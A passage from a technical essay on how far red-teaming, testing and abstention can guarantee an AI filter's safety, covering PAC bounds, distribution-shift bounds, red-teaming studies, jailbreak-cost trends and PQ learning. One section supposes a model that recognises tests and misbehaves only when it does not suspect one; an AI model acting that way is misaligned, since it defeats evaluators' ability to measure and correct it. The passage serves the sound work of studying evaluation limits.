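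The substitution also weakens the conclusion. A genuine "yes" means the filter is right on all 1,048,576 scores, while a clean run of random requests gives the developers only a PAC guarantee on Q. The filter with its threshold at 700,000, which fails on one request in 10,000, would get through even the 17,552 requests of the last query without an error about one time in six.

### Where complete checkers exist

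A complete check of the threshold filter takes two requests, one scoring at the threshold and one scoring a point below it. If the first is harmful and the second is harmless, the threshold is correct, and so are the filter's answers at every other score. Otherwise, the testers have a counterexample. Random sampling is far less efficient, but this check works only if the testers know that some threshold is correct, can produce a request with any given score, and can label it correctly.

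Complete checkers also exist for some formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes a checker that compares the target set with the entire set of strings that a proposed rule accepts, and returns strings on which the two differ. A computer can do this when, for example, finite-state machines define both sets. A finite number of labelled strings generally can't identify the whole language, so labelling individual strings can't replace this check.

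The task is harder when testers can only observe the system from outside. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) considers software that behaves like a finite-state machine. Conformance testing is certain to find any difference between the software and a proposed model of it if the testers know an upper limit on the software's number of states. In practice, that limit is hard or even impossible to determine.

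Testers can't try every input in open-ended language, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 prompts of 100 tokens. No one knows a simple class of rules that would let testers infer a model's behaviour on all those prompts from a few well-chosen ones, as they can with thresholds. There is also no exact description of correct behaviour to compare the model with.

Researchers don't agree on how to judge a single answer. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that 23 did not define harm. They then applied eight evaluators from this literature to the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models. The success rate for attacks on a model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator. One evaluator's scores showed Llama-3 to be significantly more vulnerable than Llama-2, while a human annotator's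 labels showed little difference.

All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the responses and disagreed on the other 112. The annotator counted 48 responses as successful attacks, and 39 of those were among the 112. The annotator was one of the researchers, and another person might have labelled some responses differently. Even so, the labels seem least reliable for the responses most likely to be failures, and every guarantee so far depends on the labels being correct.

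### What red teams are told to look for

If a red team can't answer equivalence queries, its results might still describe a distribution R, but R depends on the testers' instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Their instructions ranged from "make the AI behave badly" to a single named risk with its own list of subcategories.

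They then used AI agents as testers to measure how much the wording of the instructions matters. They took five real sets of instructions, from organisations including Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the levels were physical harm in general, loss of life, and directions for making ricin. The same AI attacker used all 45 versions against five models, making 22,500 attacks in total.

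For physical harm, attacks on the model GLM-5.2 succeeded 13.9% of the time with the broad instructions and about 5% of the time with either of the more specific ones. But for psychological harm, the most specific instructions did best across the five models. Changing the kind of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, almost as much as changing the model under attack (1.31).

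Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% of the time when they did not. This difference is harder to interpret, because only some of the five original sets had examples and those sets differed in other ways. The experiment also included no human testers, who might respond differently to the same wording. It measured how often attacks succeeded, which is only indirect evidence of which prompts a red team would never think to try.

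Even if red-teaming attempts were independent, a PAC guarantee on R would apply only to one set of instructions. Attempts in an adaptive campaign depend on each other, so the whole campaign counts as a single trial. Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed".

Reports of high coverage don't necessarily address this problem. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures coverage by how many of six chosen threat categories the red team activates, so six successful prompts, one per category, could earn a perfect score. Automated attackers trained only to succeed also often settle on a narrow set of prompts, according to *DiveR-CT* (2024).

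### How long it takes to find a failure

In an early experiment, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research measured both a system's failure rate on random inputs and how hard testers had to work to make it fail (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). A language model continued short stories, and a classifier filtered its output. The classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured, and the researchers treated each one it missed as a stand-in for a catastrophe.

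They trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled examples and then patched it in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote examples by hand to fool the classifier.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' examples, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that still got through.
3. Contractors rewrote examples with a tool that highlighted the words most likely to affect the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

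After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on data that included the new examples. They kept the total number of training examples the same, so that any improvement would come from the kind of examples rather than the number.

The random test used 100,033 new continuations, 2,447 of them injurious. The original classifier missed two of these, and the three patched versions missed three, two and two. All four also rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations. With two misses in 2,447, the true miss rate could be as high as about 0.26%, at 95% confidence, so the test was far too small to show whether patching had halved it. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that measuring such reliable classifiers by random sampling is very expensive.

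The time needed to find failures changed more clearly. With the tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without it, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. So the patches made failures harder for these contractors to find, but did not stop them from finding some.

Examples that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, which suggests that the patches had not created the weaknesses. It also means that the earlier rounds of red-teaming had missed those failures. A complete checker, which always reports a failure if one exists, could have missed them only while it was still reporting others.

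More recent tests of much more capable models also show attacks taking longer. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. Davies (2025), a researcher at the Institute, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to seven hours for some models. By then, the testers had still broken every system they tried.

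*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had withstood every attack FAR.AI tried, and FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many requests, below an estimated cost of $14,000. These results are useful evidence about what a jailbreak costs with the methods FAR.AI tried, but they don't rule out success by an attacker who finds a cheaper method or has more money.

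### Can variety replace a complete search?

A defender of red-teaming could accept all this but argue that a varied enough team would come close to a worst-case search, because with enough people, models and styles of attack, the testers should eventually try anything an attacker would.

A version of this argument works if each independent attempt has at least a probability q of exposing a failure whenever any failure remains. Then ln(1/δ)/q attempts without a failure show, with confidence 1 − δ, that the system is right everywhere. If testers chose scores for the filter uniformly at random, even a single wrong score would have about a one-in-a-million chance of coming up each time. About 3.1 million clean requests would then rule out any wrong score with 95% confidence. An automated tester could send that many, though it would be a lot more work than the two-request check.

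The same approach fails for prompts, because choosing uniformly among 10^470 of them would mostly produce gibberish and almost never hit a particular failure. Testers have to focus on the kinds of prompt they can think of. If a weakness affects a whole family of prompts, such as requests disguised as role-play, a varied team will probably find it. If the weakness is narrow, or belongs to a family nobody thought of, q may be effectively zero. Testers can't estimate q from their successes alone, because those give no information about failures their methods never reach.

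Adding more of the same kind of testing may help little. Fuzzing finds software bugs by running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Böhme and Falk found in *Fuzzing* that doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the known bugs, but that finding each additional bug in the same time might require doubling the machines again. At that rate, ten more bugs would take about a thousand times as many machines. Red-teamers can learn from earlier attacks in ways a simple fuzzer can't, so the effort they need may grow more slowly. Even so, a red team that quickly rediscovers known failures may be far from finding the rest.

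Ziegler and colleagues' experiment offers some support for varying the attacks and the testers. Training on earlier kinds of attack also made the classifier more resistant to tool-assisted attacks, so a patch could help against attacks that hadn't prompted it. But the contractors tended to submit borderline injuries, especially against the stronger classifiers. When the researchers used the same tool, they found failures with much more direct injuries, partly because they searched in different ways. Adding different testers therefore improved the search and showed that the contractors' slower progress was a poor guide to how serious the remaining failures were.

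## What carries over when deployment inputs differ from test inputs?

A mistake bound covers every sequence of inputs, so it still holds when users start sending different ones, provided the developers keep patching. A PAC guarantee or a clean test run covers only the test distribution Q, but real requests come from a deployment distribution P, which may be quite different.

The filter with its threshold at 700,000 lets through harmful requests with scores from 640,000 to 699,999. Suppose these now make up one in 2,000 test requests. The filter then fails on 0.05% of test requests, which meets the earlier PAC target of 0.1%. After release, word spreads that such requests get through, and they grow to 90% of all requests, so the filter fails on 90% of the requests it receives in deployment.

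Any guarantee about P therefore has to rest on some known relation between P and Q.

### A bound on the failure rate in real use

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves the best-known bound of this kind. The proof compares the tested rule h with h*, the rule in the class whose failure rates on Q and P have the smallest sum, λ.

1. When h fails on a real request, either h* fails on it too or the two rules disagree about it. So the failure rate of h on P is at most the failure rate of h* on P plus the probability, under P, that h and h* disagree.
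2. The two rules may disagree more often under P than under Q. The *discrepancy* between P and Q is the largest difference of this kind for any two rules in the class. Replacing P with Q in the disagreement term therefore adds at most the discrepancy.
3. Two rules can disagree about a test request only if at least one of them is wrong. So h and h* disagree under Q with probability at most the sum of their failure rates on Q.

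Putting the steps together gives

failure rate on P ≤ failure rate on Q + discrepancy(P, Q) + λ.

Ben-David and colleagues double the largest difference and call the result a divergence, so their version of the bound contains half the divergence.

The discrepancy depends on the class of rules. Two thresholds give different results only for scores between them, so for the filter the discrepancy is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same interval of scores. A cruder bound would compare the probabilities of all possible sets of inputs. Ben-David and colleagues reject it because it overstates the difference relevant to the class, and because nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions.

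In the example, the threshold 640,000 is right on every request, so λ is zero. If P and Q differ only in how often the band comes up, the largest difference between them on any range is the difference on the band, which is 0.9 − 0.0005 = 0.8995. The bound is then 0.0005 + 0.8995 = 0.9, which equals the filter's failure rate in real use.

### Measuring the terms

The developers can measure the failure rate on Q with labelled test requests. The discrepancy doesn't depend on correct labels, so they can estimate it from unlabelled requests, for example by training a classifier to tell test requests from real ones. The better the classifier does, the larger the estimated discrepancy. For most useful classes of rules, though, finding the best such classifier is computationally intractable. A worse classifier makes the distributions look more alike than they are, so the developers could underestimate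 the failure rate in real use.

The estimate also needs a lot of data. With m unlabelled requests of each kind and a class of VC dimension d, the theorem adds a sampling term of

4 · √((2d · ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m).

For thresholds, with δ = 0.05, bringing this below 0.01 takes about 5.8 million requests of each kind, and bringing it below 0.001 takes more than 700 million. A more direct argument for thresholds would lower these numbers, but ten times the precision would still take about a hundred times as many requests. A modest sample is enough to reveal a discrepancy of 0.9, but showing that a shift is too small to matter for rare failures takes far more requests.

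Measuring λ requires correct labels from real use, and developers with enough of them could measure the failure rate on P directly. In practice they have to assume that λ is small. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a spam filter trained on one group's email and used by someone new. In that case, λ is small if people mostly agree on what counts as spam. If the developers can label a few real inputs, they can train on a weighted mix of these and the test inputs. With the best weighting, the bound is at least as tight as with either source alone.

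### Other ways to compare the distributions

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009) named the discrepancy in *Domain Adaptation* and extended it to rules that output numbers, whose errors can vary in size. For yes-or-no labels, it is the same quantity as in the bound above, but their bound replaces h* with two rules, the best one for Q and the best one for P.

This helps when no rule is perfect. Suppose the same threshold is best in testing and in real use, it is wrong on 2% of requests in both, and the developers have found it. Then λ is 4%, and the bound of Ben-David and colleagues is 6% plus the discrepancy, while the bound of Mansour and colleagues is 2% plus the discrepancy. The Mansour bound can also be looser, for example if the best rule for real use does badly in testing. When one rule is right on everything, both bounds reduce to the failure rate on Q plus the discrepancy.

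A third bound multiplies. If no input is more than B times as likely under P as under Q, then no set of inputs is either, including the set on which the system fails. Therefore

failure rate on P ≤ B × failure rate on Q.

In the example, B is 0.9/0.0005 = 1,800, and 1,800 × 0.0005 is again exactly 0.9.

The two bounds agree here because the filter fails on the whole band and nowhere else, but more testing affects them differently. If the developers patch the filter and then run 5.4 million test requests without a failure, the rule of three puts its failure rate on Q below about one in 1.8 million. Multiplying by 1,800 limits the failure rate on P to about 0.1%, whereas the additive bound stays near 90% however many tests the filter passes.

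The additive bound is more useful than the multiplicative one when a small share of real requests is new. If 1% of real requests are of a kind that never appears in testing and the rest follow Q, the discrepancy is at most 0.01. The failure rate in deployment is then at most one percentage point higher than under Q, again assuming that λ is zero. The multiplicative bound gives no limit because the density ratio is infinite.

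Developers who know the ratio for each input can also estimate the failure rate on P directly. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method, which weights test results as importance sampling does. The estimate can be very unstable. In a test of 3,000 requests to the original filter, about 1.5 would come from the band on average, and each would add 0.6 to the estimated failure rate. More than a fifth of such tests would include none, giving an estimate of zero.

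### What no method can guarantee

A small discrepancy and a small λ are together enough for successful learning. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that neither is enough alone, whatever the learning method, even if each input has the same correct label in testing and in real use. This holds however many labelled test inputs and unlabelled real ones the learner gets.

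The first result applies when some deployment inputs never appear in testing. Suppose every real request falls in the band from 640,000 to 699,999, and no test request does. In testing, all requests below the band were harmless and all requests above it were harmful. The right threshold might be 640,000, which makes the whole band harmful, or 700,000, which makes it all harmless. The learner gets the same data in both cases, and λ is zero in both. However it labels the band, its failure rates in the two cases add up to 1, so it fails on at least half of real requests in at least one case.

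Only labels from inside the band can show which threshold is correct. If the filter keeps learning after release, it gets these labels from its own mistakes. Since 60,001 thresholds fit the test data, a filter that bisects them makes at most 15 more mistakes.

The second result is stranger, because P and Q can be nearly indistinguishable using the rules in the class. Suppose all test requests are harmless and have odd scores, while all real requests have even scores. If both are spread evenly over the scale, any range of scores contains almost the same share of each, so the discrepancy for thresholds is about two in a million. But the real requests might all be harmful, and then a filter that allows everything would pass every test and fail on every real request. Here λ is close to 1, since no threshold can allow the odd scores and block the even ones.

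No sensible risk score would behave like this, but developers could make the same mistake if they compared test prompts with real ones only on features such as topic and length, when the system's behaviour depends on some other difference between them.

Weighting the test data to resemble real use doesn't remove the problem either. Ben-David and colleagues constructed two tasks with the same labelled test data and the same unlabelled real inputs. Weighting reduces the failure rate in real use from 100% to nearly zero in one task but greatly increases it in the other. The learner has the same data in both cases, so it can't determine whether weighting will help.

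Models often do much better on new inputs than these worst-case bounds suggest. In *Beyond Discrepancy*, Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024) try to explain why. They assume that the inputs can be described in a way that makes deployment inputs resemble test inputs while keeping everything that determines the correct label. What the developers need then depends on whether they can identify that description.

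A filter might judge requests by topic or by format. If format predicts harm poorly in testing, labelled test data are enough to rule it out, and a filter based on topic can work on formats it has never seen. If both predict harm perfectly in testing, developers may find from unlabelled real requests that the topics are familiar but the formats are new, which again favours topic. If the unlabelled requests don't settle the choice either, developers need labels from real use, though perhaps only a few. The guarantees hold for large samples and assume that the candidates include a suitable way of describing requests, which developers can't confirm from test data alone.

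Developers should make tests as similar to real use as possible when measuring a failure rate, but such tests aren't always best for learning. Pérez-Guijarro (2025) proved in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* that, if one-way functions exist, a fast learner can sometimes succeed when trained on inputs from a different distribution and fail when trained on inputs from the one it will face. In one construction, the labels of a few inputs encode the right rule, but ordinary random samples almost never include those inputs. The construction is artificial, but it is a reason to collect inputs for patching separately from inputs for measurement.

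### Attacks that nobody has tried yet

Developers don't have even unlabelled examples of the inputs that future attackers will use. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) applied the discrepancy to this problem for image classifiers and *adversarial examples*, which are images with small changes chosen to make a classifier mislabel them.

They treat each attack as a distribution. To draw from it, take an ordinary image at random, let the attack alter it, and keep the original correct label. Their Theorem 5 considers a classifier trained on N altered images from several attacks. With probability at least 1 − δ, its failure rate against a future attack differs from its failure rate on those images by at most

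average discrepancy + 2R + a term of order √(ln(1/δ)/N).

The first term is the average discrepancy between the future attack and each training attack. R measures how well the class of classifiers can fit random labels, and it shrinks towards zero as N grows. With enough training images, only the discrepancy remains. It is small if any two classifiers disagree about as often on the new attack's images as on the old ones.

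The theorem shows what would make a defence carry over, but developers can't compute the bound for an attack that doesn't exist yet. The bound can also be pessimistic. If the future attack is identical to one of ten training attacks but very different from the other nine, the average discrepancy is still large. The bound has no λ, so it requires the assumption that some rule in the class labels the images from all the attacks correctly. Without that assumption, the odd and even scores would be a counterexample.

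Tramèr and colleagues tested a patch that mostly defeated the attack used to make it. An ordinary classifier mislabelled 69.6% of images altered by a fast one-step attack, and one trained against that attack mislabelled 26.6%. When the attack began with a small random change to the image, the trained classifier's error rate rose to 64.8%. Training had largely made the classifier disrupt the calculation that the attack relied on, and the random change avoided that disruption.

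They did better by also training on images altered to fool other models. They tested one type of network against 20 attacks transferred from models not used in training. Under the most effective attack, the error rate was 44.4% with ordinary training, 34.5% after training against attacks on the network itself, and 27.0% when the training also included attacks on other models.

A public contest at the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference tested such defences against attacks that their designers had not seen. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the final round had 107 defences and 156 attacks, and the organisers ran them against each other on 5,000 secret images. They ranked defences by average accuracy over all the attacks and afterwards calculated each defence's accuracy against the attack that lowered it most.

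| Defence | Average accuracy | Accuracy against its worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Best worst-case result (24th place) | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Tramèr and colleagues' model, as a baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) reports that the winning team trained its defence on 14 kinds of attack. Most of the contest's attacks were probably similar enough to those 14 for the defence to work on them too, but at least one clearly was not. A real attacker who could try several methods would choose that one, so the 95.3% is weak evidence of security.

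The baseline shows how quickly the deployment distribution can change. It won the first development round with an average of 95.3%, the same as the eventual winner's. Tramèr and colleagues then released it publicly, which let other teams design attacks specifically against it. By the final round, its average was 77.3%. The images had also changed, so the new attacks may not account for the whole drop.

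### Estimates based on disagreement

The discrepancy is computed over every pair of rules in the class, although the developers only need a bound for the rule they are releasing. For neural networks this usually makes the bound useless, because for almost any two distributions, some pair of rules disagrees much more often on one than on the other. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) therefore keeps the released rule fixed and searches only for the other rule in the pair.

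They train a *critic*, a second classifier that agrees with the released one on test inputs as much as possible and disagrees with it on real inputs as much as possible. The critic represents a bad but plausible answer to what the correct labels in real use might be. The bound is

failure rate on P ≤ failure rate on Q + (disagreement on P − disagreement on Q) + a sampling term.

Suppose test requests are spread evenly over all the scores, and real requests are spread evenly from 900,000 to 949,999. The filter with its threshold at 700,000 is right on all real requests and wrong on 5.7% of test requests. Two thresholds at the ends of the new range give a discrepancy of 0.95, so the older bound exceeds 100%. A critic that disagrees with the filter on the new range must also disagree with it on every score from 700,000 up. Those scores include 24% of test requests, so the new bound is about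 82%, which is no longer vacuous but is still far above the true error rate of zero.

The bound's one assumption is that the correct labels differ from the classifier's answers no more adversely than the critic does. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is reasonable because nobody chose the correct labels to make the classifier look bad. They tested the bound on 11 image datasets with many kinds of shift. The version based on the classifier's output scores held in 98.9% of cases, excluding one group of training methods, and was off from the true error rate by an average of 15 percentage points. Four existing methods had average errors of 7 to 11 points, but they usually underestimated the error rate, so their estimates were valid upper limits in only 12% to 30% of cases.

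The excluded methods train a network to represent test inputs and real inputs similarly. This also makes it harder for a critic to agree with the classifier on test inputs while disagreeing with it on real ones, even if the classifier has not become more accurate. With these methods, the bound held in only 75% of cases. A measure of shift becomes less trustworthy once developers train a system to score well on it.

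Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, tightened the estimate. They noticed that the critic must both agree and disagree where test and real inputs overlap. Their version trains another classifier to recognise real inputs and gives less weight to disagreement on those that could as easily have come from testing. In their comparison, this reduced the average error from 15.3 to 11.9 percentage points, but the share of valid bounds also fell, from 98.9% to 93.4%. They tested it on images and a dataset of online comments, but have not yet extended it to the open-ended output of large language models.

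An error of 12 points is acceptable when checking whether an image classifier's accuracy has dropped from 90% to 60%, but not when a filter may fail on at most one request in a thousand. The assumption about labels is also doubtful under attack. Attackers look for inputs on which the system is wrong, so the system can disagree with the correct labels on nearly every input they send. The bound then holds only if the critic can disagree with the system almost as often.

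### When a model recognises a test

A model that can tell testing from real use may behave differently in each, even if the prompts cover the same topics, much like the odd and even scores. Two versions of the model could behave identically when they suspect a test, but otherwise one could behave well and the other badly. If the class of rules includes both versions, the discrepancy is at least the difference between the rates at which the model suspects a test during testing and in real use.

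Suppose a model classifies 96% of test conversations as likely tests. Measuring the shift also requires the false-alarm rate, the share of conversations with real users that it classifies the same way. If that rate is also 96%, the classifications are no evidence of a shift. If it is 1%, the discrepancy is at least 0.95. Developers can estimate the false-alarm rate from a sample of real conversations, without judging any answers.

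Suppose a model classifies 96% of test conversations and 1% of real conversations as tests. It never misbehaves in conversations it classifies as tests, and it misbehaves in 1% of the others. It therefore misbehaves in 0.04% of tests and 0.99% of real conversations, about 25 times as often. The additive bound would allow a failure rate of 95% in real use, which is too loose to be useful. The density ratio is much more informative here. Conversations the model doesn't classify as tests make up 4% of tests and at most 100% of real use, so they can be at most 25 times as common in real use.

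The factor of 25 is based on the assumption that, when the model does not suspect a test, test conversations are otherwise like real ones. The factor is too low if the model sometimes recognises a test without mentioning it in the reasoning that testers read. Such cases may become harder to catch, since the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. If the model recognised every test, testing would never show how it behaves when it does not suspect one, and the first impossibility result would apply.

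A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently as a result. Testers could check by comparing its failure rates when it does and doesn't suspect a test. But when the model suspects a test 96% of the time, a run of 3,000 tests includes only about 120 in which it doesn't. Even with no failures in those 120, the failure rate in conversations where it doesn't suspect a test could be as high as about 2.5%, at 95% confidence.

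## Can a system be made safe by declining unfamiliar inputs?

The impossibility results in the previous section apply to systems that answer every request. A filter that may decline a request or pass it to a person can have a guarantee that holds however much deployment differs from testing.

A system with a single threshold is easy to make safe by declining unfamiliar inputs. Suppose again that the labelled test requests determine the correct answer for every score except those from 640,000 to 699,999. A filter that declines requests in that band and answers all others never gives a wrong answer, whatever requests arrive. If about 7,400 labelled requests are drawn at random from the test distribution Q, there is also at least a 95% chance that the filter declines no more than 0.1% of requests from Q.

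The same policy fails for slightly richer rules. Suppose the harmful scores form a band that could lie anywhere, and none of the test requests was harmful. The band could then fit between any two neighbouring test scores, so the label of every untested score is undecided. If the scores are fine-grained, a filter that declines all undecided scores will decline nearly every new request, even if nothing has changed since testing. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) gives the same warning about declining every input whose label the training data do not determine.

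### PQ learning

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, found a policy that declines less. They call their model *PQ learning*, where P is the training distribution and Q is the distribution the system faces afterwards. To match the earlier sections, the letters are swapped here. The learner gets labelled inputs from the test distribution Q and unlabelled inputs from the deployment distribution P, which an adversary may choose. It outputs a rule and a region of inputs in which it will answer. With probability at least 1 − δ,

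refusal rate on Q + rate of wrong answers on P ≤ ε.

The definition limits refusals on Q rather than P because the filter may have to decline every real request if all of them are of a kind that nobody tested. Wrong answers count as a share of all deployment requests, including declined ones. A filter that declines 90% of requests and answers 1% of all requests wrongly is therefore wrong on a tenth of the requests it answers.

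Their algorithm, *Rejectron*, works as follows.

1. Fit a rule h to the labelled test inputs.
2. Search the class for a rival rule that agrees with h on every labelled test input and disagrees with it on as many deployment inputs as possible, leaving out those already declined.
3. If the two rules disagree on more than a fraction ε of the deployment inputs, decline every input on which they disagree and return to step 2.
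4. Otherwise, stop. The system answers with h wherever h and all the rivals agree.

Suppose the threshold filter starts at 670,000, its test data leave the same band undecided, and 90% of deployment requests are spread evenly over that band. With ε = 1%, the first rival might be the threshold 640,000, so the filter declines scores from 640,000 to 669,999. The second is 700,000, so the filter also declines scores from 670,000 to 699,999. No other rival disagrees with the filter on the remaining 10% of requests, so it answers them all, correctly. If only 0.5% of deployment requests fell in the band, Rejectron would stop immediately, and the filter would answer every request and get at most 0.5% wrong.

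The limit on wrong answers holds because the correct rule is a possible rival. It agrees with h on every labelled input, so if h answered more than a fraction ε of the deployment inputs wrongly, the search would continue. The limit on refusals holds because Rejectron never declines a labelled test input and goes through fewer than 1/ε rivals. A region defined by so few rules is unlikely to contain the whole labelled sample and still leave out much of Q.

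With n inputs of each kind and a class of VC dimension d, the refusal rate on Q is at most ε\* and the rate of wrong answers on P is at most 2ε\*, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

ε\* = √(8d · ln(2n) / n) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n.

The filter with a lower and an upper limit has VC dimension 2, so reducing ε\* to 1% takes about 2.5 million requests of each kind. Halving ε\* takes roughly four times as many requests, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can do much better. Without a shift, halving the error takes only about twice as many.

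### Why the new inputs are necessary

The earlier filter's harmful band could lie anywhere, and its test requests were all harmless. An attacker who finds one harmful request that gets through can repeat it or send thousands of close variants. The filter can't decline requests at every score where this might happen without declining nearly everything. But in a sample of the attacker's requests, the scores cluster densely where no test request fell. Rejectron declines requests in such clusters and treats the rest as harmless.

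Goldwasser and colleagues tested this idea on images of handwritten lower-case letters. They took one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies with a barely visible change to a single pixel. These copies made up half of the deployment images. A simplified version of their method, which trained a classifier to tell training images from deployment images, refused few ordinary images and gave few wrong answers. SelectiveNet, a leading method that decides what to decline without seeing deployment images, had an error rate of 77%. Its error rate was only 0.8% when capital letters replaced the copies, so it could recognise unfamiliar images but not a repeated mistake on a familiar-looking one.

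Declining the inputs a model is least confident about has a similar weakness. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested this on geospatial image models under increasingly severe distortions. Declining the least confident 10% of predictions improved accuracy on clean images, but the improvement fell to zero as the distortions grew, and for the most overconfident models, declining made accuracy worse.

Rejectron's guarantee for a fixed batch holds even against an adversary who knows the rule h, the training data and the algorithm, but it assumes that the learner chooses what to decline after the whole batch has arrived. This suits a content filter that reviews a day's uploads overnight, but not a chatbot, which has to respond to each request before the next arrives.

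### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

Given any set of labelled examples, including contradictory ones, Rejectron must be able to find the rule in a class that makes the fewest errors. This is computationally intractable even for many simple classes. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) avoids the problem for some classes by setting a weaker requirement. Its learner gets the same data as Rejectron but makes a single decision about whether to accept the whole deployment distribution. If it accepts, its rule must have a failure rate of at most ε on P. If P and Q are identical, it must accept. Both conditions must hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

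For the threshold filter, the learner can count how many deployment requests fall in the undecided band and reject the whole batch if there are too many. If 90% fall in the band, it rejects every request, including the 10% it could have answered correctly.

For richer classes, their main method compares averages, correlations and higher-order statistics of the deployment inputs with those of Q. If these statistics match closely enough, it fits a polynomial to the labelled data. The method requires no assumption about P, and it is efficient for several classes, including linear rules, when Q has a known, regular shape such as a normal distribution. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends similar efficient guarantees to some simple neural networks, again with assumptions about Q.

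These statistical tests can reject a whole batch because of a shift far too small to matter. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) presents versions that tolerate a shift about as large as the permitted error. It also gives the first efficient PQ learners for several classes when Q has a regular shape. The method repeatedly finds regions where nearly all deployment inputs are outliers and declines the inputs in them.

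Any efficient learner that judges whole batches can be turned into an efficient PQ learner, which declines individual inputs, even though that seems much harder. Klivans, Patel and colleagues proved this in May 2026 in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*. The converse is simple, because a PQ learner can reject a batch whenever it would decline too much of it.

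If the batch learner accepts, the new learner answers everything. If it rejects, it has noticed some difference between P and Q. Now replace the test inputs in a batch with deployment inputs, one at a time. Since the chance of acceptance falls noticeably from the first batch to the last, at least one replacement must account for part of the fall. That replacement provides a test for single inputs that tells P from Q slightly better than guessing. The new learner combines many such tests to divide the inputs into regions, and runs the batch learner again within each region. It then treats the regions in three ways:

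- Where the batch learner accepts, it uses that learner's rule.
- Where nearly all the inputs come from deployment, it declines.
- Where nearly all the inputs come from testing, it may answer anything, since deployment inputs rarely fall there.

The proof requires the batch learner to work for every test distribution Q, because each region has its own distribution. A learner designed only for normal distributions doesn't qualify, since a normal distribution restricted to one region is no longer normal. The proof still works if the learner handles only distributions with a property that remains true within each region, such as inputs staying within a fixed range.

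If PQ learning of linear rules without assumptions about Q is intractable, as researchers believe, the equivalence means that judging whole batches is intractable too. But learning linear rules becomes tractable if the learner can choose inputs and ask for their correct labels before it sees any deployment inputs. In the threshold filter example, 20 well-chosen questions identify the right threshold, so the filter doesn't need to decline any inputs.

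### Declining requests as they arrive

*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives a mistake bound for a learner that can decline to answer. Requests arrive one at a time. Some are random draws from an ordinary distribution, and an adversary inserts any number of others. All have correct labels, but the learner is never told which ones were inserted. Every wrong answer counts as a mistake, while a refusal counts only if the request was a random draw.

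If the learner knows the ordinary distribution and sees the correct label after every request, it makes at most

d · ln(1 + T) / ln(4/3)

mistakes over T requests, and declines at most two ordinary requests on average. For thresholds on the continuum and a million requests, that is at most 48 mistakes, even if the adversary adapts to the learner's answers. Without the option to decline, the adversary could force a mistake on every request.

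The problem is much harder when the learner doesn't know the distribution of ordinary requests. If the adversary fixes the inserted requests in advance, the best balance over T requests for a class of VC dimension d is on the order of √(dT) mistakes and as many refusals of ordinary requests. For thresholds and a million requests, that is on the order of a thousand of each. Reducing mistakes further requires more refusals, and Blanchard and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid this trade-off.

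Not penalizing the filter for declining inserted requests makes sense if those requests are attacks. But requests from a new group of honest users would also count as inserted, so the filter could decline all of them and still satisfy the guarantee.

### The price of declining

In PQ learning, the refusal rate in deployment is at most the refusal rate on Q plus the *total variation distance* between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of inputs. A small shift therefore causes few extra refusals. When 90% of requests are of a kind never seen in testing, the bound allows the filter to decline about 90% of all requests.

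Whether that is acceptable depends on what a refusal costs. Kalai and Kanade give each refusal a fixed cost α, with a wrong answer costing 1, and choose which inputs to decline so as to minimise the worst total cost under any rule that fits the labelled data. The expected cost per request is at most

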